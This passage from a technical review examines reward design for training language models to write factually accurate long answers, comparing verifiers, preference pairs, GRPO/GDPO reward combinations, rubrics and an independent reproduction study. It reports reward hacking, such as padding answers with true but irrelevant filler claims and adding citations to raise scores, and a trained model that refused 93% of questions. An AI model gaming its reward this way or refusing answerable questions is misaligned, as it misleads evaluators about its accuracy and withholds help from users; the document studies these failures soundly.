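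The verifier was poor at judging individual claims. Even its high-confidence warnings were right only about 29% of the time, compared with about 8% if claims were flagged at random, and they covered only 18% of the contradicted claims. However, a large difference between two whole summaries may still be informative even if most individual warnings are wrong.

In the earlier calculation, when two answers with 30 claims each differed by one false claim, the more accurate one scored higher only about 53% of the time. With the same verifier, if one answer has three false claims and the other has eight, the more accurate one scores higher about 89% of the time, and the less accurate one does so only about 5% of the time. However, a developer sees only the measured difference, which can be partly due to chance. The calculation also again assumes that errors are independent.

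On 20 new patients, the share of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% when measured by the verifier that had chosen the pairs, and from 11.6% to 6.4% when measured by GPT-4o. The GPT-4o result is more trustworthy. The summaries also became about 16% longer, and GPT-4o found more supported claims in them. Two researchers, who were experts in medical text generation but not practising clinicians, compared the summaries without knowing which system had written them. They preferred VERI-DPO for faithfulness in 56 of 100 assessments and the original model in 18, with no clear preference in the rest.

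Training the model only to imitate the winners left 10.0% of claims contradicted by GPT-4o's count, so the contrast with the losers mattered. Liu and colleagues also retrained the model three times under each of several conditions:

- With random winners, GPT-4o's figure was 10.2%, compared with 7.4% for the full method.
- Without the controls on coverage and repetition, it was 8.6%, and there was about five times as much repetition. By the training verifier's count, this version looked almost as good as the full method (1.6% against 1.3%), so a developer who relied on that verifier would hardly have noticed the damage.
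- Without the limits on contradicted claims in the winner and the required warning in the loser, it was 7.1%, not significantly different from the full method.

In a further test on 1,000 patients from a newer dataset, GPT-4o's figure fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%. GPT-4o still found at least one contradicted claim in 54.4% of the summaries, down from 58.5% with the original model. The gain was much smaller on the new data, even though both datasets come from the same hospital system.

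### From claim checks to a single choice

In the migraine example, FactTune's rule gives much the same result as using precision as the reward in GRPO. Report A loses to each of the other three, so training makes the invented 73% less likely. Training has little effect on the wrong year, because it appears in both answers of every pair. Reports B and C tie, although B omits the main trial. VERI-DPO's coverage control might not distinguish them either, since it counts claims regardless of their importance.

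The winning answer in a preference pair only has to be better than the losing one. If an answer with 60% precision beats one with 50%, DPO makes the whole winning answer more likely, including the 40% of its claims that lack support. VERI-DPO limits this problem but still allows a winning answer to contain up to two claims that the method's own verifier labels as contradicted.

The pair also doesn't record how much more accurate the preferred answer was. Scores of 90% and 50% produce the same label as scores of 90% and 89%, though the one-point difference may be verifier noise. The size of a DPO update depends on how the model currently ranks the two answers, regardless of the gap in accuracy. Requiring a minimum gap removes the least reliable pairs, but the labels on the remaining pairs still don't record the size of the gap.

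Checking two answers with 30 claims each produces 60 verdicts, but a preference pair reduces them to a single choice between the answers. If the individual verdicts are reliable enough, a method such as *Mask-DPO* can keep more of this information by training on selected sentences within the pair. With a verifier as noisy as VERI-DPO's, many of those sentence labels would be wrong, so it may be safer to use the verdicts only to choose between answers when the overall gap between them is large.

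## How can a preference score and a factuality score be added together?

The simplest way to combine a preference score and a factuality score is to add them. But GRPO responds only to differences within a group of answers, so the score that varies more within a group largely determines which answers training favors. Developers have therefore also tried other rules. Most of the combinations below made long answers more accurate by automatic measures. They differ mainly in how much content or general quality the answers lost.

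### Four rules and four reports

Suppose that answer $i$ has a preference score $p_i$ and a factuality score $f_i$. A developer can combine them in at least four ways:

1. A weighted sum gives the answer $p_i + w f_i$. Good writing can then make up for errors, and $w$ sets the exchange rate.
2. A gate gives the answer $p_i$ if $f_i$ reaches a threshold, and nothing otherwise. In the strictest form, a single error costs the answer everything.
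3. A yes-or-no factuality reward is 1 if a checker finds no error and 0 if it finds any. A developer can use it alone or add it to $p_i$.
4. Separate normalization turns each score into its own GRPO advantage within the group, then adds the advantages.

In the migraine example, report A was the best written but contained an invented statistic, and all four reports gave the wrong approval year. The table combines their tournament rewards with their factual precision, first by plain addition ($w = 1$) and then by normalizing each separately.

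| Report | Tournament reward | Precision | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage, normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 1.80 | 1.25 | −0.39 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.9 | 1.57 | 0.56 | 1.02 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.9 | 1.23 | −0.42 | 0.13 |
| D | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | −1.40 | −0.76 |

With plain addition, A still scores highest. Its advantage falls only from 1.34 to 1.25, so training reinforces the invented 73% almost as strongly as it would without fact-checking. With separate normalization, C scores highest and training mildly discourages A, including the invented figure.

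The effect of a gate depends on the threshold the developer chooses. If the threshold is a precision of 0.85, A gets zero reward and the others keep their tournament rewards. C's advantage is then 1.51, and A's drops to −0.90. If the threshold is 0.75, every report passes and the rewards depend only on the ranking. If it is 0.95, every report gets zero reward and the group has no effect on training.

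A yes-or-no check gives no signal here either, because all four reports contain the wrong year and fail. Adding the check to the tournament reward leaves the advantages from the ranking unchanged, so A wins again. If C alone had given the right year, it would have passed and gained a point on the others. But the check would still have treated A, which has two errors, the same as B and D, which have one each.

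None of these rules corrects the shared year, because the advantages in each column still sum to zero.

### When one score varies more than the other

A loses so little under plain addition because the tournament rewards vary much more than precision does, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.043 respectively. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning written music into programs, describes how high-variance rewards can dominate the advantage if a developer adds the rewards before normalizing, even when others have substantial weights.

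A larger $w$ can fix this for one group. In the example, C overtakes A when $w$ exceeds 3.3, and A's advantage turns negative when $w$ exceeds 6.7. But the right $w$ depends on the spread of precision, which varies from group to group.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, introduced separate normalization as a general remedy. (This is the GDPO that served as a baseline for Tournament-GRPO.) For $n$ rewards, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

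$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k \, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_k)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation come from the rollout's own group. GDPO then normalizes the totals once more across all the prompts in the batch. Each group's totals already sum to zero, so this last step rescales them without changing their order.

For the four reports, separate normalization is equivalent to plain addition with $w \approx 8.6$, the ratio of the two standard deviations. GDPO recalculates this weight for every group, which is convenient when differences in precision reflect real differences in accuracy but a drawback when they are noise. In the earlier calculation, the noisy verifier's measured precisions varied with a standard deviation of about 0.057 even when the answers were equally accurate. If a developer adds these precisions, without weighting, to the rewards from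 one knockout tournament, the noise makes up about 3% of the variance in the total, compared with half under separate normalization and equal weights.

So GDPO is suitable when the factuality score reliably separates the answers in a group, but it can do harm otherwise. Liu and colleagues could not have seen this problem in their experiments on tool calls, mathematics and programming, where most rewards came from definite checks, such as whether a final answer was correct or a program ran.

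Their own argument for GDPO was that GRPO can lose distinctions between rewards. Suppose two rollouts are scored on two yes-or-no checks, and the first fails both. GRPO gives the second rollout the same advantage whether it passes one check or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. GDPO gives it twice as much advantage for passing both as for passing one. In five runs on tool calls with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since used GDPO to train a search agent with several rewards.

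Changing the reward weights doesn't always change what a model learns. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Staying short was much easier, and the model learned it first. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often answers ran over the limit. They clearly ran over more often only when the weight was cut to a quarter.

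A gate that gave the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, it raised accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics test, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. If pleasing a preference judge is easier than getting facts right, it may similarly help to let only accurate reports earn preference points. But unlike a mathematics answer, a report can be partly correct, and one with 30 claims will often contain at least one mistake, so the developer has to choose an accuracy threshold that some reports can reach.

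### Precision, detail and a preference

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* is the most direct attempt to add a preference to a factuality score for long answers. If VeriScore finds $T$ claims in an answer and accepts $F$ of them, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the answer beats a reference answer}]$$

An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues give a reason for each term:

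- The first is factual precision, with 1 added below the line so that an answer without claims doesn't cause division by zero.
- The second rewards supported claims, to offset the incentive to say less. The logarithm makes each further claim worth less than the one before.
- The third guards against true but irrelevant claims. In an early experiment, a model that was asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then filled its answer with correct facts about immigration law.

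For the third term, the original model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before training, writes its own answer to the question and then judges whether that answer or the rollout is better. The rollouts compete with the original model's answer, not with each other, so several rollouts in a group can win, or none.

The weights determine how many errors a win can outweigh. With $\mu = 0.1$ and 30 claims, turning one unsupported claim into a supported one adds $1/31$, or about 0.03, so a win is worth slightly more than three claims. In the migraine example, the precision term gives A $8/11 \approx 0.73$ and C $9/11 \approx 0.82$. If A beats its reference answer and C doesn't, A moves ahead, with 0.827 to C's 0.818. If both win, C stays ahead. The method uses a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so such a narrow lead has little effect on training.

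The team trained the model with different combinations of terms and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
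| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, preference | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the lowest win rate, 36.9%, had the highest precision and many supported claims, so someone who looked only at the claim counts would have chosen it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that its answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

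Adding the preference term lowered precision by 1.6 points but raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. This good tradeoff suggests that preference and factuality scores can make up for each other's weaknesses. The preference score mostly restored relevance and general quality, and the accuracy came from the verifier.

The detail term turned out to be optional, and the main published model omits it ($\lambda = 0$), so its reward contains only precision and the preference. Even with precision alone as the reward, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 in this experiment. The extra 1 in the formula may be part of the reason, since an answer with a single true claim gets 0.5 instead of 1, and an entirely true answer needs 19 claims to reach 0.95. The team also began with supervised training on detailed reasoning examples, which may have made very short answers less likely.

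The main model gained 23.1 points in precision and made 23% more supported claims. Its win rate was above 50% on five of the six benchmarks. Training with DPO on pairs chosen by VeriScore gave almost the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. Since those pairs were chosen without regard to helpfulness, the fairest comparison is with GRPO trained on precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%. The preference term therefore seems to explain more of the improvement in quality than the switch from DPO to GRPO.

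The team used VeriScore for both the training reward and the final measurements, but ran it with different models. The judge also changed, from an 8-billion-parameter model in training to GPT-4o in the evaluation, so it is less likely that the trained model had learned only one judge's preferences. No person checked the claims or the preferences. About a third of the trained model's claims still lacked support.

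### Full marks only for answers without a contradiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, took a different approach and left out the preference entirely. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward works as follows:

1. Before training, the team searches the web for each prompt and stores up to ten relevant pages.
2. For each rollout, a program picks the eight most relevant passages from those pages.
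3. Qwen3-32B reads the prompt, the whole answer and the passages, and looks for contradictions.
4. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any.

The argument for a yes-or-no reward is that a model can exploit partial credit. If the reward is the share of accepted claims, the model can raise it by adding safe statements or by phrasing sentences in a way the claim extractor handles well, without removing the error. With a yes-or-no reward, those changes don't raise the reward while a detected contradiction remains. The yes-or-no check also needs only one verifier call per answer, and it ran two to four times as fast as VeriScore.

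The model could learn to give uninformative answers, because an answer such as "I don't know" contains no contradiction and gets the full score. To keep answers useful, the method penalizes the model for drifting from its original version, with weight $\beta$. In tests of different values, $\beta = 0.001$ led to short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 preserved answer quality. The main run with the 8-billion-parameter model nevertheless used 0.001, so the safe value may depend on the model.

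The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The middle column averages two tests of long answers. AlpacaEval uses a model judge to compare general answers.

| Training | Unsupported claims | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, judge's score for quality | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
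| Reinforcement learning, yes-or-no reward | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The yes-or-no reward cut unsupported claims slightly more than VeriScore did and lowered the original AlpacaEval score only slightly. The difference was larger on the smaller Qwen3-4B, where 37.7% of claims were unsupported with the yes-or-no reward and 46.9% with VeriScore. Rewarding only a judge's quality score made the answers less factual on both models. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

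The shorter answers had almost as many correct claims as the longer ones. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6. Correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, while wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5. Developers would want this result, although the biographies had few correct claims even before training.

The comparison with VeriScore is not entirely fair because the VeriScore baseline had no preference term, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had already found that a reward without one lowers the win rate. The results show that the yes-or-no reward beats precision alone, but they don't show whether it beats precision plus a preference score. *Only Say What You Know* also compared VeriScore with the yes-or-no reward and found almost no difference on a combined measure of precision and recall.

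It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from having only two values. Chen, Asai and colleagues gave VeriScore two values as well, by treating scores above 0.5 as a pass, and general quality still suffered. Quality also suffered when the verifier that looks for contradictions gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes-or-no result. They conclude that the method needs both a check of the whole answer and a yes-or-no result. But a pass mark of 0.5 is much looser than allowing no errors, so this test doesn't show how a strict version of VeriScore would do.

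The check covers only one of the four faults well. The paper defines an answer as correct if all its information is supported, but the reward is based only on whether the passages contradict it. If none of the eight passages mentions how many patients stay on the migraine drug, the invented 73% passes. A report that leaves out the main trial also passes.

Length is another difficulty for research reports, because one failed claim fails the whole answer. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of passing, an answer with 30 claims passes only 4% of the time. About 71% of groups of eight answers would then contain no passing answer, and the model would learn nothing from them. At 99% per claim, a 30-claim answer passes 74% of the time, but a 300-claim report passes only 5% of the time. A verifier that misses contradictions would let more answers pass, which would give the model more groups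 to learn from but would also reward answers with contradicted claims.

### Adding a list of required points

Neither of these rewards specifies what an answer should contain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, added a rubric for this purpose and compared five rewards under the same conditions. They combined three quantities:

- Grounding, $G$, is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The judge compares the answer with a supplied document, or with what it has learned itself if there is no document.
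- Coverage, $C$, is the score on a rubric of required and optional points. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a rubric for the question, and another model merged the two.
- Preference, $P$, is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one that the original model wrote earlier, and 0 otherwise. The judge's instructions tell it not to focus on factuality.

If an answer covers $a$ of $m$ required points and $b$ of $n$ optional ones, then

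$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8 \cdot \dfrac{a}{m} & \text{if a required point is missing} \\[2mm] 0.8 + 0.2 \cdot \dfrac{b}{n} & \text{if all the required points are there} \end{cases}$$

Optional points therefore count only once the required ones are complete. (If the rubric has no optional points, a complete answer gets 0.8.)

The team used GRPO to train two models, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Llama, on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with documents. The table gives the published averages over four tests. Grounding is the share of answers in which every factual sentence had support, and $F$ is the number of supported sentences.

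| Reward | Qwen: grounding | Qwen: coverage | DeepSeek: grounding | DeepSeek: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 0.206 | 0.364 |
| $G$ | 0.412 | 0.334 | 0.512 | 0.163 |
| $G + 0.1\log(1+F) + 0.1P$ | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.496 | 0.223 |
| $0.5G + 0.5C$ | 0.258 | 0.480 | 0.499 | 0.457 |
| $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1P$ | 0.273 | 0.499 | 0.382 | 0.461 |
| $C$ | 0.097 | 0.546 | 0.149 | 0.528 |

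On Qwen, grounding alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but lowered coverage. The rubric alone raised coverage to 0.546, but only about one answer in ten had no unsupported sentences. Factual sentences per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7 with grounding alone and rose to 36.0 with the rubric alone. An answer with more factual sentences is more likely to contain an unsupported one, so some of the drop in fully supported answers with the rubric would occur even if the model were no less accurate per sentence.

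In early runs with the DeepSeek model, rewarding grounding alone made answers shrink within a few training steps, so the team had to add a penalty for answers too short to judge.

The reward in the third row adapts the formula from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, replacing precision with strict grounding. Its general bonuses for supported sentences and for winning a comparison did not restore coverage to its original level on either model.

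Both mixtures that included a rubric improved both grounding and coverage. The clearest gains were on FACTS Grounding, a test that requires answers to rely on a supplied document. There, training the DeepSeek model with $0.5G + 0.5C$ raised the share of fully supported answers from 0.37 to 0.78 and coverage from 0.62 to 0.73. This suggests that grounding and coverage conflict less when the model has the evidence in its context, as a research system usually does.

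The tests may explain part of the apparent conflict on Qwen. One of the four asks for biographies without providing a source. On that test, coverage fell from 0.39 to about 0.04 whichever reward was used in training, even the rubric alone, so the grounding reward probably wasn't the cause. Averaged over the other three tests, coverage fell only from 0.48 to 0.43 after training with the grounding reward alone. Training with a mix of the grounding and preference rewards raised coverage on those tests to 0.65 and grounding from 0.25 to 0.36.

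### What the preference term added

Comparing the two mixtures gives a rough test of the preference term. On Qwen, the mixture with this term had slightly better grounding (0.273 against 0.258) and coverage (0.499 against 0.480). On the DeepSeek model, coverage was about the same, but grounding was much worse with the term (0.382) than without it (0.499).

That drop would be a warning to anyone adding a preference to a factuality reward, but the evidence for it is weak. The coverage weight also changed, from 0.5 to 0.4, so the comparison doesn't isolate the preference. The published figure may be wrong as well. The paper's separate results for the four tests average 0.451 for the mixture with a preference, not 0.382, which would reduce the gap from about 0.12 to 0.05. The figures for the mixture without a preference agree. (The separate results also suggest that the main table swapped the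 DeepSeek rows for $G$ alone and for $G$ with the general bonuses. Both rows have high grounding and low coverage, so this hardly affects the conclusions.)

The preference had a clearer effect on creative writing, which training didn't target. The win rate against a fixed set of answers rose from 0.180 to 0.292 on Qwen and from 0.028 to 0.058 on the DeepSeek model. The rubric alone did best on Qwen, at 0.376, and grounding alone did worst, at 0.108.

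Wang and colleagues recommend the mixture with a preference because it was the only reward that beat the original model, in both model families, on grounding and on two outside tests, creative writing and a checklist benchmark. On Qwen, the reward with general bonuses also improved grounding and the checklist score, and fell only 0.002 short of the original model's creative-writing score. The paper reports no repeated runs, so differences this small mean little.

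With ten required points, each additional point adds $0.4 \times 0.08 = 0.032$ to the reward, so even at a preference weight of 0.1, a win is worth about three required points. Removing the last unsupported sentence adds 0.5, equivalent to about sixteen points, while removing one of several adds nothing. When every answer in a group has at least one unsupported sentence, the grounding term cancels and only coverage and preference determine the advantages. A model that often makes mistakes could therefore learn mostly from these two terms, neither of which measures factual accuracy.

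### One list of claims for several rewards

Commercial developers combine many more scores. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes two models for professional research trained by Thomson Reuters, a company that sells legal, tax and news services. The reward library used to train them includes scores for factuality, relevance, completeness, citations and style.

Extracting claims takes several model calls per answer, so the team does it once and reuses the list. One judge decides whether each claim is relevant to the question. Another checks the claim against the sources that its paragraph cites. A third reviews the unsupported claims and accepts those that follow from claims already verified. This helps the system accept conclusions that combine several sources, which VeriScore often rejects. A separate rubric measures completeness.

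Each claim then gets points for its outcome, and the factuality score is the average of these points. The table also shows how the outcomes changed during the smaller model's first stage of reinforcement learning.

| Outcome for the claim | Points | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited source supports it | 1 | 47% | 65% |
| Cited source partly supports it | 0.5 | Mostly flat | Mostly flat |
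| No citation or no support | 0.1 | 13% | 1% |
| Cited source is irrelevant | 0.05 | 19% | 14% |
| Cited source contradicts it | 0 | Little net change | Little net change |

The rise in supported claims is substantial, but the share of contradicted claims rose to 9% partway through and ended only 0.2 points below where it started. Chen, Parker and colleagues find it reassuring that this share didn't grow, though that is less reassuring to a reader who wants fewer false statements.

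One possible explanation is how the reward scores each claim. In a report with ten claims, replacing a contradicted claim with an uncited one raises the score by 0.01, while giving an uncited claim a supporting source raises it by 0.09. A contradicted claim therefore scores almost the same as an uncited one, and adding citations is an easy way to raise the score. In a separate reward for questions about supplied documents, the team uses a harsher scale that penalizes a contradicted claim more than one the documents don't mention.

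For reasoning and drafting tasks, the team combines rubric criteria with a geometric mean. One weak criterion lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average, but doesn't cancel the other criteria as a gate would. If four criteria get 7 out of 7 and the fifth gets 1, the ordinary average is 5.8 and the geometric mean is 4.7. In the migraine example, A would still outscore C, because A's precision of 0.8 isn't low enough. The geometric mean of tournament reward and precision is 0.89 for A and 0.77 for C. The team keeps strict gates for outright failures, such as a response that isn't the kind of document the user asked for.

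The team also tests whether a judge's scores are steady enough before using them as a reward. It scores the same answers several times and compares the spread among answers with the spread among repeated scores for one answer:

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{\text{variance of scores within a group}}{\text{variance of repeated scores for one answer}} - 1$$

A signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) near zero means that the differences within a group are almost all noise. Checking the ratio would be sensible before normalizing a factuality score separately, since normalizing can magnify noise. However, this test can't detect consistent mistakes. A verifier that accepts the same false claim every time has steady scores and passes. The team therefore uses the ratio as a first screen and relies on experts to judge whether a reward measures the right thing.

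This checking takes a lot of hardware. In the first stage for the smaller model, 32 GPUs ran the judges and another 96 handled training for almost five days.

The finished models don't show a consistent gain in factual accuracy outside the training tasks. On the team's general factuality benchmarks, the smaller model scored 61.1, up from 58.8 for the open model it started from. The larger model scored 73.7, down from 76.2 for its starting model. Both models also went through other training, so these changes can't be attributed to the combined reward alone.

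## Do the gains hold up when others repeat the experiments?

Most of the evidence that fact-checking rewards make long answers more accurate comes from the teams that designed them. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, independent researchers at the company Factiverse and three European universities rebuilt five methods in October 2026. They couldn't fully reproduce any of the five, and when they trained one model with each method, no version clearly beat the untrained model. Some training runs were much smaller than the originals, so the study is better evidence that the gains are hard to reproduce than that the methods don't work.

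Of the five methods, FLAME uses separate preference pairs for helpfulness and accuracy, and FactAlign labels single sentences. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* uses a reward that adds a preference term to factual precision. The reproduction team calls this reward FactGRPO. The other two methods, KnowRL and FAITH, train on short factual questions.

### KnowRL and FAITH

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, used GRPO to train models that reason at length before they answer. Their reward has three parts:

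- The format earns 1 point if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
- A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 point and a wrong answer −1.
- The reasoning earns the share of its claims that a knowledge base supports, between 0 and 1.

The second part encourages refusing. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering scores an average of $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ points, so refusing scores higher whenever $p$ is below two-thirds. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the models in this experiment were right about 2% of the time.

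Training a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model this way lowered its share of wrong answers on 300 SimpleQA questions from 78.0% to 57.7%, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. Fewer wrong answers benefit users, but the number of correct answers stayed at five.

The claim check contributed little to this change. With only the format and claim parts of the reward, 80.7% of answers were wrong. With only the format and correctness parts, 60.7% were wrong, close to the result for the full reward.

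Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, tried to make a model's answers reflect what it has learned:

1. The model answers each training question six times.
2. A program measures how many of the answers are right and how much their meanings vary.
3. The result puts the question in one of four states, such as "has the knowledge and answers consistently". A description of the state goes into the prompt.
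4. PPO trains the model with a reward for a correct answer plus an amount that depends on the state.
5. When the trained model answers a new question, a second model checks the answer against Wikipedia passages and can correct it.

The reward in step 4 is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{the answer is correct}] + u(\text{state})$$

where $u$ is 2, 1, −1 or −2. The state belongs to the question, so every answer to that question gets the same $u$. Like the penalty for the shared wrong date in the migraine example, $u$ can't favor one answer over another. By this formula, a refusal also earns no more than a wrong answer, unless the stored correct answer is itself a refusal.

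### Repeating the original experiments

The reproduction team first tried to repeat each experiment in its original setup. The table compares some of the main results.

| Method | Measure | Published | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Lead over ordinary preference training in biography precision, points | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| FLAME | Win rate against ordinary preference training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained | Change in F1@100, points | +24.8 | −2.6 |
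| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Change in biography precision, points | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FAITH, without the Wikipedia step | Change in precision, points | +1.2 | +0.3 |

In the reproduction, FLAME again made biographies more accurate than ordinary preference training did, but the answers became less helpful. FLAME's code and reward models were not public, so the team used substitutes and a newer judge. Any of these changes could have lowered the win rate.

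FactAlign's released model kept most of its reported gain when retested. Its precision on 190 questions was 73.0%, compared with 67.5% for the Llama 3 8B model it started from. That is a gain of 5.5 points, while Huang and Chen reported 6.6. Unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer without a drop in supported ones, so the model did not get its higher score by writing less. The failed retraining is weaker evidence against the method, because the reproduction team left out the general preference data that FactAlign depends on.

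KnowRL's published gain also reproduced, but it was misleading because the accuracy measure excludes refusals. On the team's 500 questions, refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%. The original model answered nine questions correctly, while the trained model attempted 35 and got two right (5.7%).

When the team retrained KnowRL, the model ended up refusing almost always in every run that used the released code's learning rate or skipped the initial supervised training. A run that included the supervised training and used the paper's lower learning rate kept refusals near 0.2%. Whether KnowRL leads to refusals therefore depends heavily on settings that differ between the paper and its code.

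For FactGRPO, the team ran 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights, instead of the whole model. It had predicted a gain far below the published one. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, too little to show whether a higher reward would have meant more accurate answers.

FAITH's small gain shrank further. The model never refused to answer, although it supposedly couldn't answer 17% to 56% of the questions, depending on the test set. The complete published system gained about ten points, which suggests that most of its benefit came from looking up passages after training rather than from the reward.

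The team wrote to all five groups about differences between their papers and released materials. Only the FAITH group had replied by the time the team's paper came out. They supplied missing data for the Wikipedia step and confirmed that they had lost one of its configuration files.

### One model and one set of tests

For a fairer comparison, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each method, using adapters throughout. They then used VeriScore to check the models' answers to requests for biographies and to Alpaca-Fact, a set of general requests for factual information. The table shows the results for 490 biographies. For the last column, a language model removed claims that didn't address the request before scoring.

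| Training | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | F1 without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.036 |

FAITH's precision is an artifact of its very short answers. The supervised stage, which trained the model to imitate short answers, cut the average biography from 274 words to three, and the length did not recover afterwards. Judging FAITH on biographies is arguably unfair, because Dong and colleagues define their task as answering questions briefly. But they also present FAITH as a general method for making models more factual, which is why the reproduction team included it.

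The only other statistically significant gain is FactGRPO's F1 of 0.342, which is 0.017 above the untrained model's. Its significance depends on $K$, the target number of claims used to calculate F1. The team set $K$ at 20, the median claim count in an earlier group of models. Adding the final FactGRPO model to that group would have raised $K$ to 23, and the gain would no longer have been significant. On Alpaca-Fact, no method significantly beat the untrained model.

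A test that can detect a difference of 0.017 would have shown a gain close to the published ones, so these models did not improve much by this measure. It is less clear whether the rewards or the training were the cause.

Most of the methods begin with supervised training on example answers. The later stage, which uses the reward or the preference data, changed long-answer precision and F1 by less than three points, and none of the changes was significant. The rewards may have little effect, or the training may have been too light. FLAME's results fit the second explanation. When the team scored the answers with FLAME's own reward, adjusted for length, the untrained model did slightly better than the FLAME model, so training had not raised the reward it was meant to raise.

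FLAME was at a further disadvantage. It relies on training a model on its own answers to factual requests, but in the common test the model was trained on answers from a larger one, Llama 2 70B.

The team also trained each method only once, so it couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs. Larger models, longer training or updates to the whole model could give different results.

### True claims that don't answer the question

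The reproduction team argues that the rewards favor length, format or brevity over accuracy. Its main example is what it calls filler claims, which are true but irrelevant to the request. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, an early FactGRPO model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil.

The factuality part of the reward for that answer was 0.93. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$, this part is $F/(T+1)$, so 13 supported claims out of 13 would be enough. Three possible answers show the problem:

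| Answer | Supported claims | Factuality part |
|---|---|---|
| Admits having no information and stops | 0 of 0 | 0 |
| Attempts a biography with 12 supported claims out of 27 | 12 of 27 | 0.43 |
| Admits having no information and describes garden designers | 13 of 13 | 0.93 |

Winning the comparison with a reference answer adds only 0.1 to the reward, so the preference part can't make up the difference. The early model had mistakenly been trained without the preference part. The team repeated the run with the full reward and found no measurable benefit, though a small benefit would have been hard to see with so few training steps.

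Chen and colleagues had already warned that using automatic factuality scores directly as a reward led to several kinds of reward hacking, including less detailed answers. They included the preference part of the reward to guard against irrelevant facts, but the Diego Suarez example suggests that this part has too little weight when the model has learned almost nothing about the subject.

However, although the reward can be exploited, most of the filler in FactGRPO's answers was probably there before training. Filler claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, but the other methods that wrote full biographies had similar or higher shares, up to 46%. The untrained model also wrote filler. Removing irrelevant claims lowered its average number of supported claims per biography by 1.4, from 12.0 to 10.6, and lowered FactGRPO's by 1.1. On Alpaca-Fact, the untrained model lost 4.0 and FactGRPO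 lost 4.4, so training may have had a small effect. The reward doesn't discourage filler, and longer training might increase it.

The true shares may be lower, because the language model used to remove irrelevant claims also removed many relevant ones. Two of the paper's authors independently judged a sample of claims. Where they agreed, 99% of the claims the model kept were relevant, but so were 45% of those it removed.

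### How reliable are the scores?

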